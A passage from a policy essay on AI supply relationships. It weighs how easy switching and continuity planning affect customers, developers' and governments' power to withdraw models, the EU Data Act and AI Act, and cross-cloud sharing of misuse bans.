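Easier switching better protects customers from unfair treatment. A company that can leave within a month doesn't have to accept every new price or retention rule, and a supplier that knows this may be more careful before closing an account.

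Continuity planning could also make a dangerous model easier to withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues worried that developers would hesitate to shut down a model once many products depended on it. If hospitals and banks had working fallbacks, a developer or government could withdraw the model sooner and with less harm. In this respect, continuity planning increases control over the model, even though it makes each customer less dependent on the supplier.

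The counterargument is that a supplier can sometimes enforce a rule only because the customer depends on it. OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor may have helped it get stronger protections from SpaceX. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and Clubic reports speculation that both companies had commercial reasons to settle. But such a threat is weaker against a customer that can quickly replace the model. The Israeli military unit that lost some of its Microsoft services had reportedly already moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre.

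Sovereignty measures often transfer the power to stop a model instead of removing it. If a European company ran a European model in Europe, the US government would lose much of its power to stop the model, but the European Commission could still ask for its withdrawal under the AI Act. Misuse would become harder to stop mainly where the US government and the Commission disagreed about what counted as misuse, or where the replacement was an open-weight model that no supplier could withdraw.

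Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by treating data and access to models separately. A suspended customer usually has a good claim to its own files, unless the files are the problem, as the recordings of Palestinians' phone calls were. It has a weaker claim to use the same model through another host. The Data Act requires the old provider to help with a move but doesn't require a new provider to accept the customer, so the new provider can still run its own checks and ask why the customer left.

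Developers could also tell every cloud that sells their models when they ban a customer for serious misuse. This would stop a banned bank from continuing on Bedrock, but it would also spread mistaken bans. If Google had automatically shared its suspension of Railway with AWS, Railway might have lost both hosts within minutes. Developers should share a ban only after a person has reviewed the evidence and the customer has had a chance to reply, and should use a faster, temporary block for attacks already under way.
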